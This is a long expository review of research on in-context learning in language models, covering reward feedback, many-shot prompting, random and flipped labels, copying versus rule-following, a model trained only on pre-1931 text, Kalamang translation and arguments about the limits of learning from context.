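In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) had models sort bank customers' questions under 77 headings without giving them any correct answers in advance. After each guess, a program reported whether the heading was right. Qwen2.5-7B, which has about seven billion weights, went from 6.2 to 72.2 per cent accuracy. Inverting the reports or leaving them out removed nearly all the gain.

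However, the program chose which guesses the model saw. It kept only the correct ones and put a random tenth of them into each new prompt, so the model read demonstrations it had found by trial and error. When the prompt held all the recent guesses, each marked right or wrong, the models did not learn effectively. They learned somewhat from a random sample of right and wrong guesses, but less than from the correct ones alone.

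*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) left the failures in and reported much better results. GPT-4.1 had 50 attempts at each of 100 puzzles in which the player must make 24 from four numbers. Each prompt contained the earlier attempts, with a score for every step, and an instruction either to try something different or to build on the best attempt. GPT-4.1 solved 90 per cent of the puzzles at least once, compared with 49 per cent when its attempts were independent. GPT-4.1 assigned the scores itself, so the prompt added no outside information, and the gain must have come from searching better with abilities it already had.

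Another of their experiments did bring in outside information. The model tried to write the abstracts of papers published after its training, and was scored on how much of each real abstract's wording it matched. It was still improving after 200 attempts, long after the rival methods had levelled off.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, doubt that the rewards matter much. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B its own earlier programs and the share of tests each had passed. The model improved, but nearly as much when the scores were inverted, random or missing. They then ran a controlled comparison on 360 pairings of a model with a programming problem. The model did best with the true scores in only 14 pairings. In 133 it improved, but at least one kind of false score worked just as well, and in the other 213 it did not improve.

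Showing a model a failed program even made it more likely to write the same program again. For the worst program in the prompt, the rate rose from 0.7 to 3.1 per cent, and adding the program's true low score reduced it only to 2.5 per cent. The scores had some effect, but the models mostly imitated the programs they were shown.

This fits Monea and colleagues' results better than it first appears to. If a model copies its past answers largely regardless of whether they were wrong, using a program to remove the wrong ones helps a great deal. Song and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with it. GPT-4.1 did significantly worse when they told it to try something different but gave it no scores, so the scores seem to have mattered there. Kwon and colleagues tested only small and mid-sized models, and larger ones may make better use of rewards.

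In practical work, feedback is usually richer than a number. ByteDance Seed (2026), in *EdgeBench*, gave five AI agents 134 long tasks in areas such as software, science and games, with test results, error messages and graders' verdicts along the way. Over 12 hours, the average score closely followed an S-shaped curve,

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\mathrm{mid}}/t)^{\beta}},$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling, $t_{\mathrm{mid}}$ the time taken to get halfway there, and $\beta$ the steepness. The same shape fitted runs of 72 hours on 18 of the tasks. Since $S(t)$ is the best score so far, it can't fall, and even blind guessing would raise it. But continuous work beat a series of fresh starts, so the agents were making some use of their experience. Not all of that was in-context learning, because they could also save files, and their software condensed the history when it grew too long.

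### Hundreds and thousands of examples

GPT-3's context window had room for about a hundred short examples. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 2,000, using a small Llama 2 model adapted to read 80,000 tokens. On five classification tasks, going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised the model's accuracy by an average of 36.8 points. With few examples, prompting generally beat a lightweight form of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning usually overtook prompting eventually, but it needed far more examples than the model's window could hold.

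Bertsch and colleagues concluded that the model mainly looks up relevant examples and does not build a complicated rule out of all of them, and the results seem to support this. On the bank questions, picking examples that resembled the question gave an advantage of 51.5 points when the prompt held one example, but only 4.9 points when it held 1,500, since a large random set will usually include something similar. Accuracy also hardly changed when they stopped the examples from attending to distant examples.

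How far the improvement goes depends partly on the kind of task. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) separates tasks where a few similar examples are enough from tasks that depend on all the examples together. The best models did well on the first kind up to 64,000 tokens, but many models' performance on the second kind had already dropped sharply at 16,000.

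Larger models don't necessarily keep improving for longer as examples are added. On a task with 151 categories, Bertsch and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B levelled off quite early, and some of their gain came from learning which category names were allowed. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), accuracy rose with more examples, peaked and then declined, falling steeply beyond 900. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) describes a similar rise and fall, in which the longest prompts did worse than a prompt with no examples.

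Results from long prompts need careful interpretation because a longer text can also be harder. In *CL-bench* (2026), every model got worse at applying new material from its context as the context grew, and the most robust, GPT-5.1, solved 16.2 per cent of tasks above 32,000 tokens. But the longer contexts also contained more to learn. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using tasks that should get easier with length, such as working out a rock-paper-scissors player's habits from a record of games. It tested 30 models on prompts of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Accuracy sometimes rose at moderate lengths but declined at long ones.

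The models tested at the longest setting included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, which could retrieve single facts almost perfectly. Many of the models barely beat simple baselines at learning patterns, especially in forecasting. That comparison may be a little harsh, because markets are hard for anyone to forecast. The decline in performance as the context grew is more serious, because a model could have avoided it by ignoring all but the last few thousand tokens.

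## Do the examples teach a task or only identify one the model already knows?

Researchers now usually call the two ends of Brown and colleagues' spectrum task recognition and task learning. They have tried to separate the two, mostly by changing the answers in the demonstrations.

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that the examples help GPT-3 locate a task it learned in pretraining. If so, any clear way of specifying the task should work as well. They tested this on French-to-English translation with two of the smaller GPT-3 models. With OpenAI's original prompt format, the larger model scored 18.7 with no examples and 27.9 with ten. With a bare layout of "French:", the phrase, and then "English:", it scored 33.3 with no examples. Adding one example to that layout lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example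 as part of a continuing story. With ten examples the score was 33.4, about the same as with none.

This result covers only one task, where, as with Romanian, the model has little to learn from examples. OpenAI had also reported 38.3 for a similar model with 64 examples, a score Reynolds and McDonell couldn't try to reproduce because of limits on prompt length. Still, their result means that a jump from zero-shot to few-shot scores can reflect a bad zero-shot prompt.

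### Inference over known tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the recognition view a mathematical form. Documents tend to stay on one theme, so a model that predicts text well has to work out what kind of document it is reading. A biography, for example, often gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", the same ability picks out the step from name to nationality, and the model continues with "Polish". If we treat each such pattern as a task, the prediction is an average over tasks:

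$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{task}} p(\text{output} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt}) \, p(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt}).$$

The second factor is the weight of each task. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to how common the task was in pretraining (its prior probability) times how likely the prompt would be if that were the task. If the training text has this structure and the model predicts it perfectly, the model's probabilities will agree with the formula without a separate procedure for computing it.

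Suppose a model knows two tasks for film reviews. In the ordinary task, good reviews are labelled "positive", and in the flipped task they are labelled "negative". In each task, 10 per cent of labels are wrong by that task's own standard. The ordinary task has a prior probability of 0.99 and the flipped task 0.01. A demonstration with a flipped label is then nine times as likely under the flipped task (0.9) as under the ordinary one (0.1).

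The odds in favour of the flipped task start at 1 to 99, and each flipped demonstration multiplies them by nine. After two demonstrations the odds are 81 to 99, a probability of 45 per cent, and after three they are 729 to 99, a probability of 88 per cent.

| Flipped demonstrations | Probability of the flipped task | Probability of "negative" for a new good review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 11% |
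| 1 | 8% | 17% |
| 2 | 45% | 46% |
| 3 | 88% | 80% |
| 4 | 99% | 89% |

The model had both tasks from the start, though this looks like learning because the predictions change with each example and end up contradicting what the model would have predicted without any. If the flipped task had a prior of zero, multiplying it by nine would leave it at zero, however many demonstrations the model saw. The two views differ here because a model that can really learn tasks could acquire one it didn't start with.

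Xie and colleagues assumed that the task in the prompt was among those covered in training. They proved that, with enough examples, the predictions become as good as possible, provided each example adds more information about the task than is lost through the unnatural transitions between examples. To test this, they trained small networks on artificial text generated from five hidden patterns. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from five new patterns. It also failed in a network trained on only one pattern, which would never have needed to infer which pattern its text came from.

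*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) proved a related result for limited numbers of examples and also concluded that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. Both proofs assume that the pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks. They show that recognizing the task would be enough to produce in-context learning from such text, but they leave open whether GPT-3 does anything more.

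### Random labels

If examples only identify a task, it shouldn't matter much whether their answers are right. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by replacing the examples' answers with random ones from the same set of labels. They used six language models, from one with 774 million weights up to GPT-3, and 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, usually with 16 examples per prompt. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The models still did better than with no examples.

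Other parts of the demonstrations mattered more. Swapping the inputs for unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text, but made little difference when the model instead scored how well each label predicted the text. Showing only inputs or only labels was about as bad as showing no demonstrations. So the models used the demonstrations as a guide to the kind of text, the allowed answers and the format. Min and colleagues concluded that the models do not learn new tasks at test time if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels, but that they do under a broader definition that includes adapting to the format.

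The worked example explains this result quite well. Each ordinary label divides the odds of the flipped task by nine, and each flipped label multiplies them by nine. If eight of 16 random labels are ordinary and eight are flipped, the factors cancel, and the probability of the ordinary task stays at 99 per cent.

But a model might also know a third task, in which the labels are just noise. If that task replaces the flipped one, with a prior of 0.01, and half the labels are right, its probability is 7 per cent after four demonstrations, 38 per cent after eight and 97 per cent after sixteen. A Bayesian model that knew about noisy labels would therefore ignore a few random labels but be misled by many.

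Later studies found larger effects from wrong labels. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) shows that averaging over many datasets hides big differences between them. On a hate speech dataset, GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, did up to 80 points worse with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. Across 17 datasets, each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points. The datasets where labels hardly mattered were mostly ones the model did poorly on even with correct labels, so there was little accuracy to lose.

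In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) measured the probability that models gave to the correct label as well as how often they ranked it first, since a model can become much less sure of an answer without changing it. They tested models from the Llama and Falcon families on nine tasks, using every number of demonstrations that would fit in the context window. When a model could do a task at all, random labels in the demonstrations almost always made its predictions significantly worse. For the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion weights, this happened on all nine tasks. On film reviews, its typical probability for the correct label fell by about 40 per cent.

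The damage grew with the number of examples and was greater in larger models, which helps explain why Min and colleagues saw so little of it. They used 16 examples, and only one of their models had more than 20 billion weights. Their finding still holds for small models with short prompts, but it does not hold for in-context learning in general.

Evidence about memorisation also supports the recognition view. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, found that demonstrations make models reproduce more memorised training data, and that the inputs produce most of this effect even without their labels. Where demonstrations improved performance, the improvement was very strongly correlated with the amount of memorised material. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to distrust results on old public benchmarks, which may be in the models' training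 data.

### Flipped and meaningless labels

A model that ignores random labels may still be able to learn an alternative rule from examples, because random labels don't contain one. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues used consistently flipped labels, which follow a rule the model could learn, with 16 demonstrations per label. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples would get less than half right.

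The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent to 22.5 per cent when all the labels in the prompt's examples were flipped. A perfect reversal would have taken it to 9.7 per cent, so the model had mostly followed the prompt. The original GPT-3 models fell no lower than chance, and the accuracy of smaller models in other families often barely changed. Google's PaLM fell to 31 per cent, but versions further trained on instructions never went significantly below chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override what a model learned in pretraining emerges with size. The evidence for size is clearer in PaLM, whose different sizes were trained on the same data, than in OpenAI's models, whose sizes and training were partly secret.

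GPT-3's score is a little surprising, because the model had followed swapped category names in Frieda Rong's test, where vegetables were labelled "sport". Rong described a few favourable cases, whereas Wei and colleagues averaged over several datasets, some much harder than telling vegetables from sports.

The flipped-label results are also hard to explain on the Bayesian account. In the worked example, the flipped task is practically certain after four demonstrations, and these prompts had 32. With any reasonable prior on the flipped task, GPT-3's accuracy on the original labels should have fallen far below chance. With a prior of zero, it should have kept answering normally. Kossen and colleagues found a similar intermediate result in the Llama and Falcon models. With flipped labels, the models gave the flipped answer more often than chance, including small models that should have failed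 according to Wei and colleagues' conclusion. But they remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and their certainty levelled off. Stating in the prompt that the labels were flipped helped at first but didn't remove the gap.

The order of the examples also mattered. Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of ordinary and flipped demonstrations and found that predictions leaned towards whichever kind came last. In the worked example, by contrast, order makes no difference, because multiplying by nine and dividing by nine gives the same result in either order.

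*AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply statistical assumptions, mentions another test that language models fail. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian's probabilities shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. If the flipped task has a probability of 1 per cent before any demonstrations, the first demonstration may raise or lower it, but the average over possible demonstrations, weighted by the model's predicted probability of each, should still be 1 per cent. Some researchers take the failure as proof that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. That seems right for exact Bayesian inference, but the failure is weaker evidence against the looser idea of task recognition, because the small networks that Xie and colleagues trained on their artificial text were also sensitive to order, with accuracy varying by 10 to 40 points.

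Wei and colleagues avoided the conflict with pretraining by replacing "positive" and "negative" with words like "foo" and "bar", which gave no hint of the answer. Small models lost a lot of accuracy, while large ones lost very little. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM performed at chance with 8 billion and 62 billion weights and well above it with 540 billion.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, used the two kinds of replacement to measure recognition and learning separately. Random labels give the model no information about which label belongs with which input, so any success must come from recognition. To measure learning, they replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and removed all instructions. They also drew a new pairing of labels and replacements for each prompt, because the models tended to associate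 even "0" with "negative". They tested GPT-3, Llama and OPT (a family of open models) on 16 classification datasets, using models with 350 million to 175 billion weights.

Performance with random labels was about the same at every model size and with any number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with eight examples, was about 10 points better than guessing. Performance with abstract symbols started lower but rose steeply with size and, in the larger models, with the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract symbols as with the correct labels. The largest Llama model improved in the same way but didn't quite match its performance with correct labels. The trend was weaker on harder tasks.

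These curves are the best evidence that recognizing a task and learning one are different abilities. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two compete during pretraining, and that in-context learning is worse where the competition is stronger.

However, a model that learns to sort reviews into "3" and "7" may not be learning an entirely new task. As with Rong's swapped categories, it can already tell praise from complaint, though it must still work out from the examples that the labels mark this difference. Pan and colleagues acknowledged that models might do this by mapping the examples back to concepts from pretraining, which could be called an advanced form of task recognition.

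Kossen and colleagues ran a test in which models could rely less on prior knowledge. They gave models private messages between two of the authors and asked who had written each one. The messages can't have been in the training data, and no model could have known how these two people write to each other. All the Llama 2 models beat chance, the larger ones by more, and accuracy rose with the number of examples. Of the models tested, only the smallest instruction-trained Falcon failed. The models may well have had a general idea of authorship and a good sense of style, but they must have learned from the prompt which style belonged to which person.

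### Building a new task out of old ones

A third possibility is that the model combines tasks it already knows. To answer "foo" for a good review, it could first judge the review positive and then convert "positive" to "foo". Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, compared this idea with pure recognition and with the idea that models run a general learning algorithm. They used Llama 2 on two sets of reviews and one set of news stories.

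One experiment kept the texts and replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens. The largest model averaged above 80 per cent with 32 examples, so it could not have been recognising the task from a fixed list of complete tasks. Another experiment kept the labels and altered the texts by a fixed rule, which also changed layout words like "Review". The altered texts contained the same information, but the model stayed at or below chance even with as many examples as fit in its context window. A simple statistical classifier trained on the same 32 examples scored about 50 per cent, compared with 41 for guessing.

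Li and colleagues' experiment shows that in-context learning in Llama 2 depended heavily on the inputs being readable. They also concluded that the model does not learn new tasks with a general learning algorithm, which is too strong. Their classifier barely learned the disguised task either. A learning algorithm inside a language model would presumably work on the meanings that the network extracts from text, and altering the text destroys those meanings. A person who learns quickly from examples would also struggle if the examples were in an unknown code.

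Their evidence that the model combines tasks comes from testing the second step alone. They gave the model pairs of label words and arbitrary tokens, with no reviews, and asked it to complete another pair. The pairings it learned better this way also tended to be the ones it handled better in the full task, though the correlations were modest (0.34 to 0.42, where 1 is perfect). Meaningful pairings were easier than random ones. On a dataset with many categories, the model scored 95.8 when each category name was paired with a synonym, 84.5 with an antonym and 59.8 with a random token.

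To explain how a model could have learned in pretraining to turn "positive" into a random word, Li and colleagues suggested that it might go through a chain of synonyms. They showed that such chains can lead from "positive" to "tang". The model learned these mappings too, but scored lower on longer chains. This explanation is hard to test, because almost any two words can be connected with enough links. A simpler possibility is that the model has a general ability to repeat a pairing it has just read. The task it already knows would then be "use the pairs above", and the prompt would supply the pairs.

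The Bayesian account also comes closer to learning if the tasks a model knows from pretraining can have blanks in them. Pretraining can't supply the styles of two private correspondents, but it can supply the task "sort these texts by author" with the styles left blank. Filling in those blanks from the examples is both inference over known possibilities and learning something new, and the distinction matters less the more blanks there are.

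On this evidence, in translation, ordinary sentiment classification and similar tasks, a few examples mostly identify a task the model already knows, whatever the model's size. Recognition explains nearly all of what examples did in the smallest models of 2020 to 2023, which gained little from examples with new labels. Larger models also learned new pairings of inputs and labels, as long as the inputs were in a form they could already process. Neither recognition nor learning explains the results with flipped labels well, since models often ended up somewhere between the old rule and the new one.

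### Copying or following the rule

Arbitrary labels leave one more doubt. A model can often get the right answer by finding the most similar example and copying its label, without working out any rule. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task in which copying and following the rule lead to different answers. Each prompt describes a tiny invented language with lines like these:

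```
small dap = dap-il
big trum = trum-or
one fen = fen-um
many pab = pab-nak
small one gib = gib-il-um
small many vok = vok-il-nak
big one zud = zud-or-um
big many wug =
```

"Big" adds "-or" and "many" adds "-nak", so the answer is "wug-or-nak". A model that copies the endings from the nearest example, "big one zud", will write "wug-or-um" instead. The words and endings change with every prompt. Four of the 30 possible endings can be matched to the four meanings in 657,720 ways, and a model can't have a separate task stored for each.

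Of 17 models, six gave clearly more probability to the copied answer, eight gave clearly more to the correct one, and three were in between. The table's second column gives the copied answer's share of the two answers' combined probability. The third shows how often the correct answer ranked first among the four combinations of endings, where guessing would give 25 per cent. The last shows how often the model wrote the correct word when given no choices.

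| Model | Share for the copied answer | Correct answer ranked first | Correct word written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 91% | 3% | 1% |
| Pythia 12B | 80% | 7% | 3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 50% | 34% | 6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9% | 86% | 43% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 9% | 84% | 54% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 16% | 79% | 33% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 100% | 93% |

Size alone doesn't explain these results. Even the model with 12 billion weights in Pythia, a family of open models from 2023, copied, while a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion followed the rule. Larger Qwen3 models did do better than smaller ones. The 2023 conclusion that small models recognise tasks and large ones learn them therefore partly reflected how developers trained models at the time.

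Yang and colleagues also blocked the models' attention to single parts of the prompt. When they hid the "-um" of the nearest example from Pythia 2.8B, it went from preferring the copied answer by about 8 to 1 to preferring the correct one by about 13 to 1. Hiding the word "many" in the question made Qwen3 8B prefer the copied answer. Pythia's difficulty was in producing combinations that the prompt had not shown, which it rarely did. It did use the question, because changing its internal state at "many" could redirect it to another combination already in the prompt.

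Copies of OLMo-2 7B saved during pretraining show the change. Up to 336 billion tokens, the nearest example influenced the answer more than the word in the question did, and by 630 billion the word had more influence. The model didn't beat chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it took until around 3.6 trillion to reach even a 15 per cent success rate at writing the word unaided. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. The comparison is loose because GPT-3 was 25 times larger than this OLMo model and had different data, but its training may have ended before this ability had developed much.

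Further training can produce the ability quickly. Yang and colleagues continued training SmolLM2, a copying model with 1.7 billion weights, on text in which 3 per cent was invented documents that defined endings and then used them. After 50 million tokens, the copied answer's share had dropped from 82 per cent to almost nothing. Real passages that defined a term and used it later had no such effect. In a separate experiment, they turned real documents into exercises with a definition and a question that depended on it. Training on these exercises raised accuracy by 17.6 points when the model sorted questions by type using made-up labels, but it did not improve the model's performance on the invented languages.

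## Can a model learn from its context what its training never contained?

It is hard to prove that GPT-3's training text lacked a particular task, but a model can't have read about something invented after its training text was written. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested whether Talkie, a model trained only on English text from before 1931, could write Python programs after reading a few in its prompt. GPT-3's "Gigamuru" was a new name for a familiar kind of thing, whereas computer programming itself was new to Talkie.

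### Python for a model from 1930

Talkie has 13 billion weights and trained on 260 billion tokens of old books, newspapers, journals, patents and court rulings, so it is similar in scale to the 13-billion-weight version of GPT-3. Levine and colleagues tested it on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem gives the opening of a Python function and a description in English, and a program checks the model's code by running it. They put several randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt, allowed 100 attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeded.

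That is a generous rule. If a model has a probability $p$ of success on each attempt, its chance of solving the problem at least once is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{100}.$$

With $p$ at 1 per cent this comes to 63 per cent, and even at 0.1 per cent it is nearly 10 per cent. The score therefore measures whether the model can produce a correct program at all, which suits the question here, but it would be a poor guide to how well the model programs.

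Levine and colleagues tested a series of these vintage models, trained with increasing amounts of computation. Each had a twin with the same architecture, trained on modern web pages, which include code. The vintage models did far worse than their twins but improved slowly and steadily with scale. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to a function in the prompt.

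The most interesting success involved a cipher. The prompt included a function that replaced each letter $x$, numbered from 0 to 25, with $(x + 5) \bmod 26$, so that "hello" became "mjqqt". Talkie had to write the decoding function. It did so correctly by copying the encoding line and changing the plus to a minus.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests "an understanding of inverse functions", and it may. Letter-shifting ciphers go back to Julius Caesar, and plenty of algebra was in print by 1930, so Talkie could have known from training that subtracting five undoes adding five, and only the notation would have been new. But a model that tends to copy the nearest function with an occasional random change might also produce the minus sign in at least one of 100 attempts. Knowing how many of the attempts made this change and how many made others would help distinguish the two explanations.

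The gap between the twins reflects the quality of the training text as well as the missing code. Levine and colleagues had to rely on scanned print, and scanning software garbles a lot of it. In controlled experiments, models trained on such scans learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. However, Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and numeracy, so bad scans are unlikely to explain most of the very large gap in Python.

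The training text also wasn't entirely old. A filter removed documents with anachronistic phrases, but it could miss modern introductions to old books and modern documents with the wrong date attached. An earlier version with seven billion weights had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-weight version had also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Some programming text could have slipped in the same way, but that seems less likely. An editor's footnote to an old history book is more likely to mention the United Nations than Python, and a model trained on much code would probably have managed more than one-line programs.

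So Talkie probably did learn a little Python from its prompt. Larger vintage models would be a better test, and in April 2026 Levine and colleagues were training one at about GPT-3's level. They also want to know whether such models could arrive at later discoveries, such as Alan Turing's 1936 work on computation. That is a much harder test, because the prompt would not contain the discovery.

### A language from a grammar book

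Kalamang, spoken by fewer than 200 people in western New Guinea, is almost absent from the web. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, by Garrett Tanzer and colleagues (2023), tested whether language models could translate it when given material from a linguist's grammar, a word list and a small collection of translated sentences. On a 100-point scale of overlap with a reference translation, the best model results were 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could fit the whole book in its context, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials.

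The model seems to learn little from the grammar book's explanations of the language. The book also contains many translated example sentences, and when Seth Aycock and colleagues tested the two separately in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, also from 2024, almost all of the improvement came from the examples. They got comparable results by fine-tuning an ordinary translation model, which can't use explanations.

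Grammatical information was more useful for tasks about grammar, such as judging whether a sentence is well formed, than for translation. Aycock and colleagues got their best results on the grammar tasks from a short summary of the language's main features. The models could therefore use some grammatical description, but a book's explanations of how sentences work didn't improve their translations.

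Learning from the example sentences is still learning, since the models can't have known the Kalamang words before the prompt supplied them. But it is closer to looking things up, which is also what Bertsch and colleagues thought their model did with a thousand labelled bank questions. A person, by contrast, can read that a suffix marks the object of a sentence and apply it to a noun that appears nowhere in the book. Yang and colleagues' invented languages did require this sort of recombination, and several recent models managed it, but each language had only a few endings and fitted into eight lines.

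### Maps that the model builds but hardly uses

Some researchers have looked inside the network for signs that it has taken in something new. Core Francisco Park and colleagues (2025) gave familiar words new relations to each other. A small version of their set-up would place nine words on a grid:

```
apple   river   chair
stone   cloud   piano
horse   glove   lemon
```

The model reads a long random walk across a grid of words, such as "apple river cloud stone horse glove", in which each word is a neighbour of the one before. It is never shown the grid itself. In ordinary English, "cloud" has little to do with "piano" or "glove", but in the walk it keeps appearing next to them. Park and colleagues found that, after enough text, the model's activations for the words came to match the layout of the grid, with neighbours closer together.

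Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, repeated the experiment on grids of 16 and 25 words, and on lines of the same sizes. They used three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2 13B. One of their measures compares the distances between neighbours with the distances between all pairs:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}.$$

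Here $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$ over its recent appearances, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. As the walk went on, $E$ generally fell, which means neighbouring words moved closer together relative to the rest.

Lepori and colleagues then tested whether the models could use these maps. When a model had to continue a walk that began its own reply, it reliably chose a valid next word. It did much worse when the same walk was in the user's message and it had to continue the walk in a separate reply, after a few formatting tokens. The maps in the activations were about equally good in both cases, so map quality doesn't explain the difference. Longer walks didn't help.

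In a second task, the models had to apply a rule on the grid. After the walk, the prompt gave up to ten pairs of words in which the second word was, for example, two squares below the first, and the model had to complete a new pair. The best result was around 40 per cent correct, on the smaller grid. For the rule "one square below", that is hardly better than picking a random neighbour, which would be right 33 per cent of the time. It is a better result for "two squares below", because those words never appear side by side in the walk.

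When Lepori and colleagues listed the coordinates of every word in the prompt, some models got more than 75 per cent right on the smaller grid, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. They also found that the map was weaker in the words' activations when the words appeared in the example pairs. They call the learned maps largely "inert", meaning that the information is there but has little effect on the answer.

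This may happen partly because attention mixes information from nearby tokens. The representations of words that keep appearing together may pick up information about each other, whether or not this serves any purpose, and the map would then be partly a by-product of this mixing. Either way, the experiments are a good reason not to treat a neat pattern in the activations as proof that the model has learned something it can use.

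Lepori and colleagues also tested four models that write out their reasoning before answering: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5. These did better on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models answered almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid. Given only the walk, they could often, but not always, say that it came from a grid, and hints about the shape improved their performance on the rule task. These models could use a structure that the prompt spelled out, but often couldn't work out the structure and then use it. The models tested were strong in 2025, and newer ones may do better.

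### Byrnes's argument about new fields

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes (2026) argues that there is a general limit to what a model can learn from its context. Byrnes is a physicist by training and an AI safety research fellow at Astera. He imagines a giant textbook on a new field of science, very different from anything in a model's training data. He thinks that a model with this textbook in its context, and no change to its weights, could not understand the field, criticise it or build on it. In his view, if a model's training data contained no linear algebra, for example, a shelf of linear algebra textbooks in its context would not make it a useful mathematician in that area.

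In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes compares this to giving an adult from 30,000 BC a database drawn from a thousand textbooks and asking for a cheaper lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). An entry on eye safety would mention pulsed lasers, nanoseconds and beam diameters, which would mean nothing to this person. Looking the terms up would lead to more unfamiliar terms. Lidar designers do look things up, but only after years of study have changed their brains.

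Current models seem not to have this problem because their training covers nearly every subject people have written about. On this view, a model that uses a long technical document well is mostly relying on knowledge that was already in its weights.

The essay's title refers to a second thought experiment, which gives a reason for the limit. A deep Q network is a program that learns to play Atari games by trial and error, changing its weights as it goes. Suppose a transformer trains on a complete record of such a network improving at a game over a million moves, then carries on playing with its own weights frozen. Byrnes expects that, even with every move in its context, the transformer will not keep improving over the next ten million moves to the point of playing in ways the network never did.

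An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power would do better. It could consider every possible program, find that the deep Q network's own learning rule best explains the record, and run that rule. Training a transformer searches only the much narrower set of computations that its forward pass can perform. With its weights frozen, the transformer would have to reproduce in its activations what the deep Q network did through millions of weight updates. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to get the result of those updates is to run them and actually change the weights.

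Part of the difficulty is that many of the steps must happen in sequence. A commenter on LessWrong, where the essay appeared, made this point more sharply than the essay does, saying that a transformer's number of layers limits how many gradient descent steps it can imitate in one forward pass, however long its context is. The tenth layer can use what the ninth computed for earlier tokens, but the first layer can't use anything the last one computed. A longer text therefore lets the model do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. GPT-3 has 96 layers, while its training took roughly a hundred thousand steps, each starting from the result of the previous one.

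### Replies and answers

The replies came from LessWrong readers, some of them pseudonymous. They raise real problems for the argument, but few settle anything.

A model can get around the limit on serial steps by writing out its reasoning. Each token it produces is fed back in at the first layer, so writing 10,000 tokens would take a network as deep as GPT-3 through nearly a million layers in sequence. Byrnes anticipated this, and wrote in a footnote that replacing one forward pass with 10,000 passes of written reasoning changes nothing in the essay. That seems too quick for the point about serial steps, because written reasoning removes most of that limit.

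The model can pass only a little information back to itself with each token, though. A token from GPT-3's list of 50,257 carries at most about 16 bits, and the last layer's results can return to the first layer only as text. The model also reads its notes with the same weights it had before. These unchanged weights are a better answer to the reply about writing than the limit on information is. Students who return to their first-year notes after a long course understand them differently because their brains have changed. Byrnes doubts that any system of notes could let a 15-year-old do the work of an expert with 20 years in a field.

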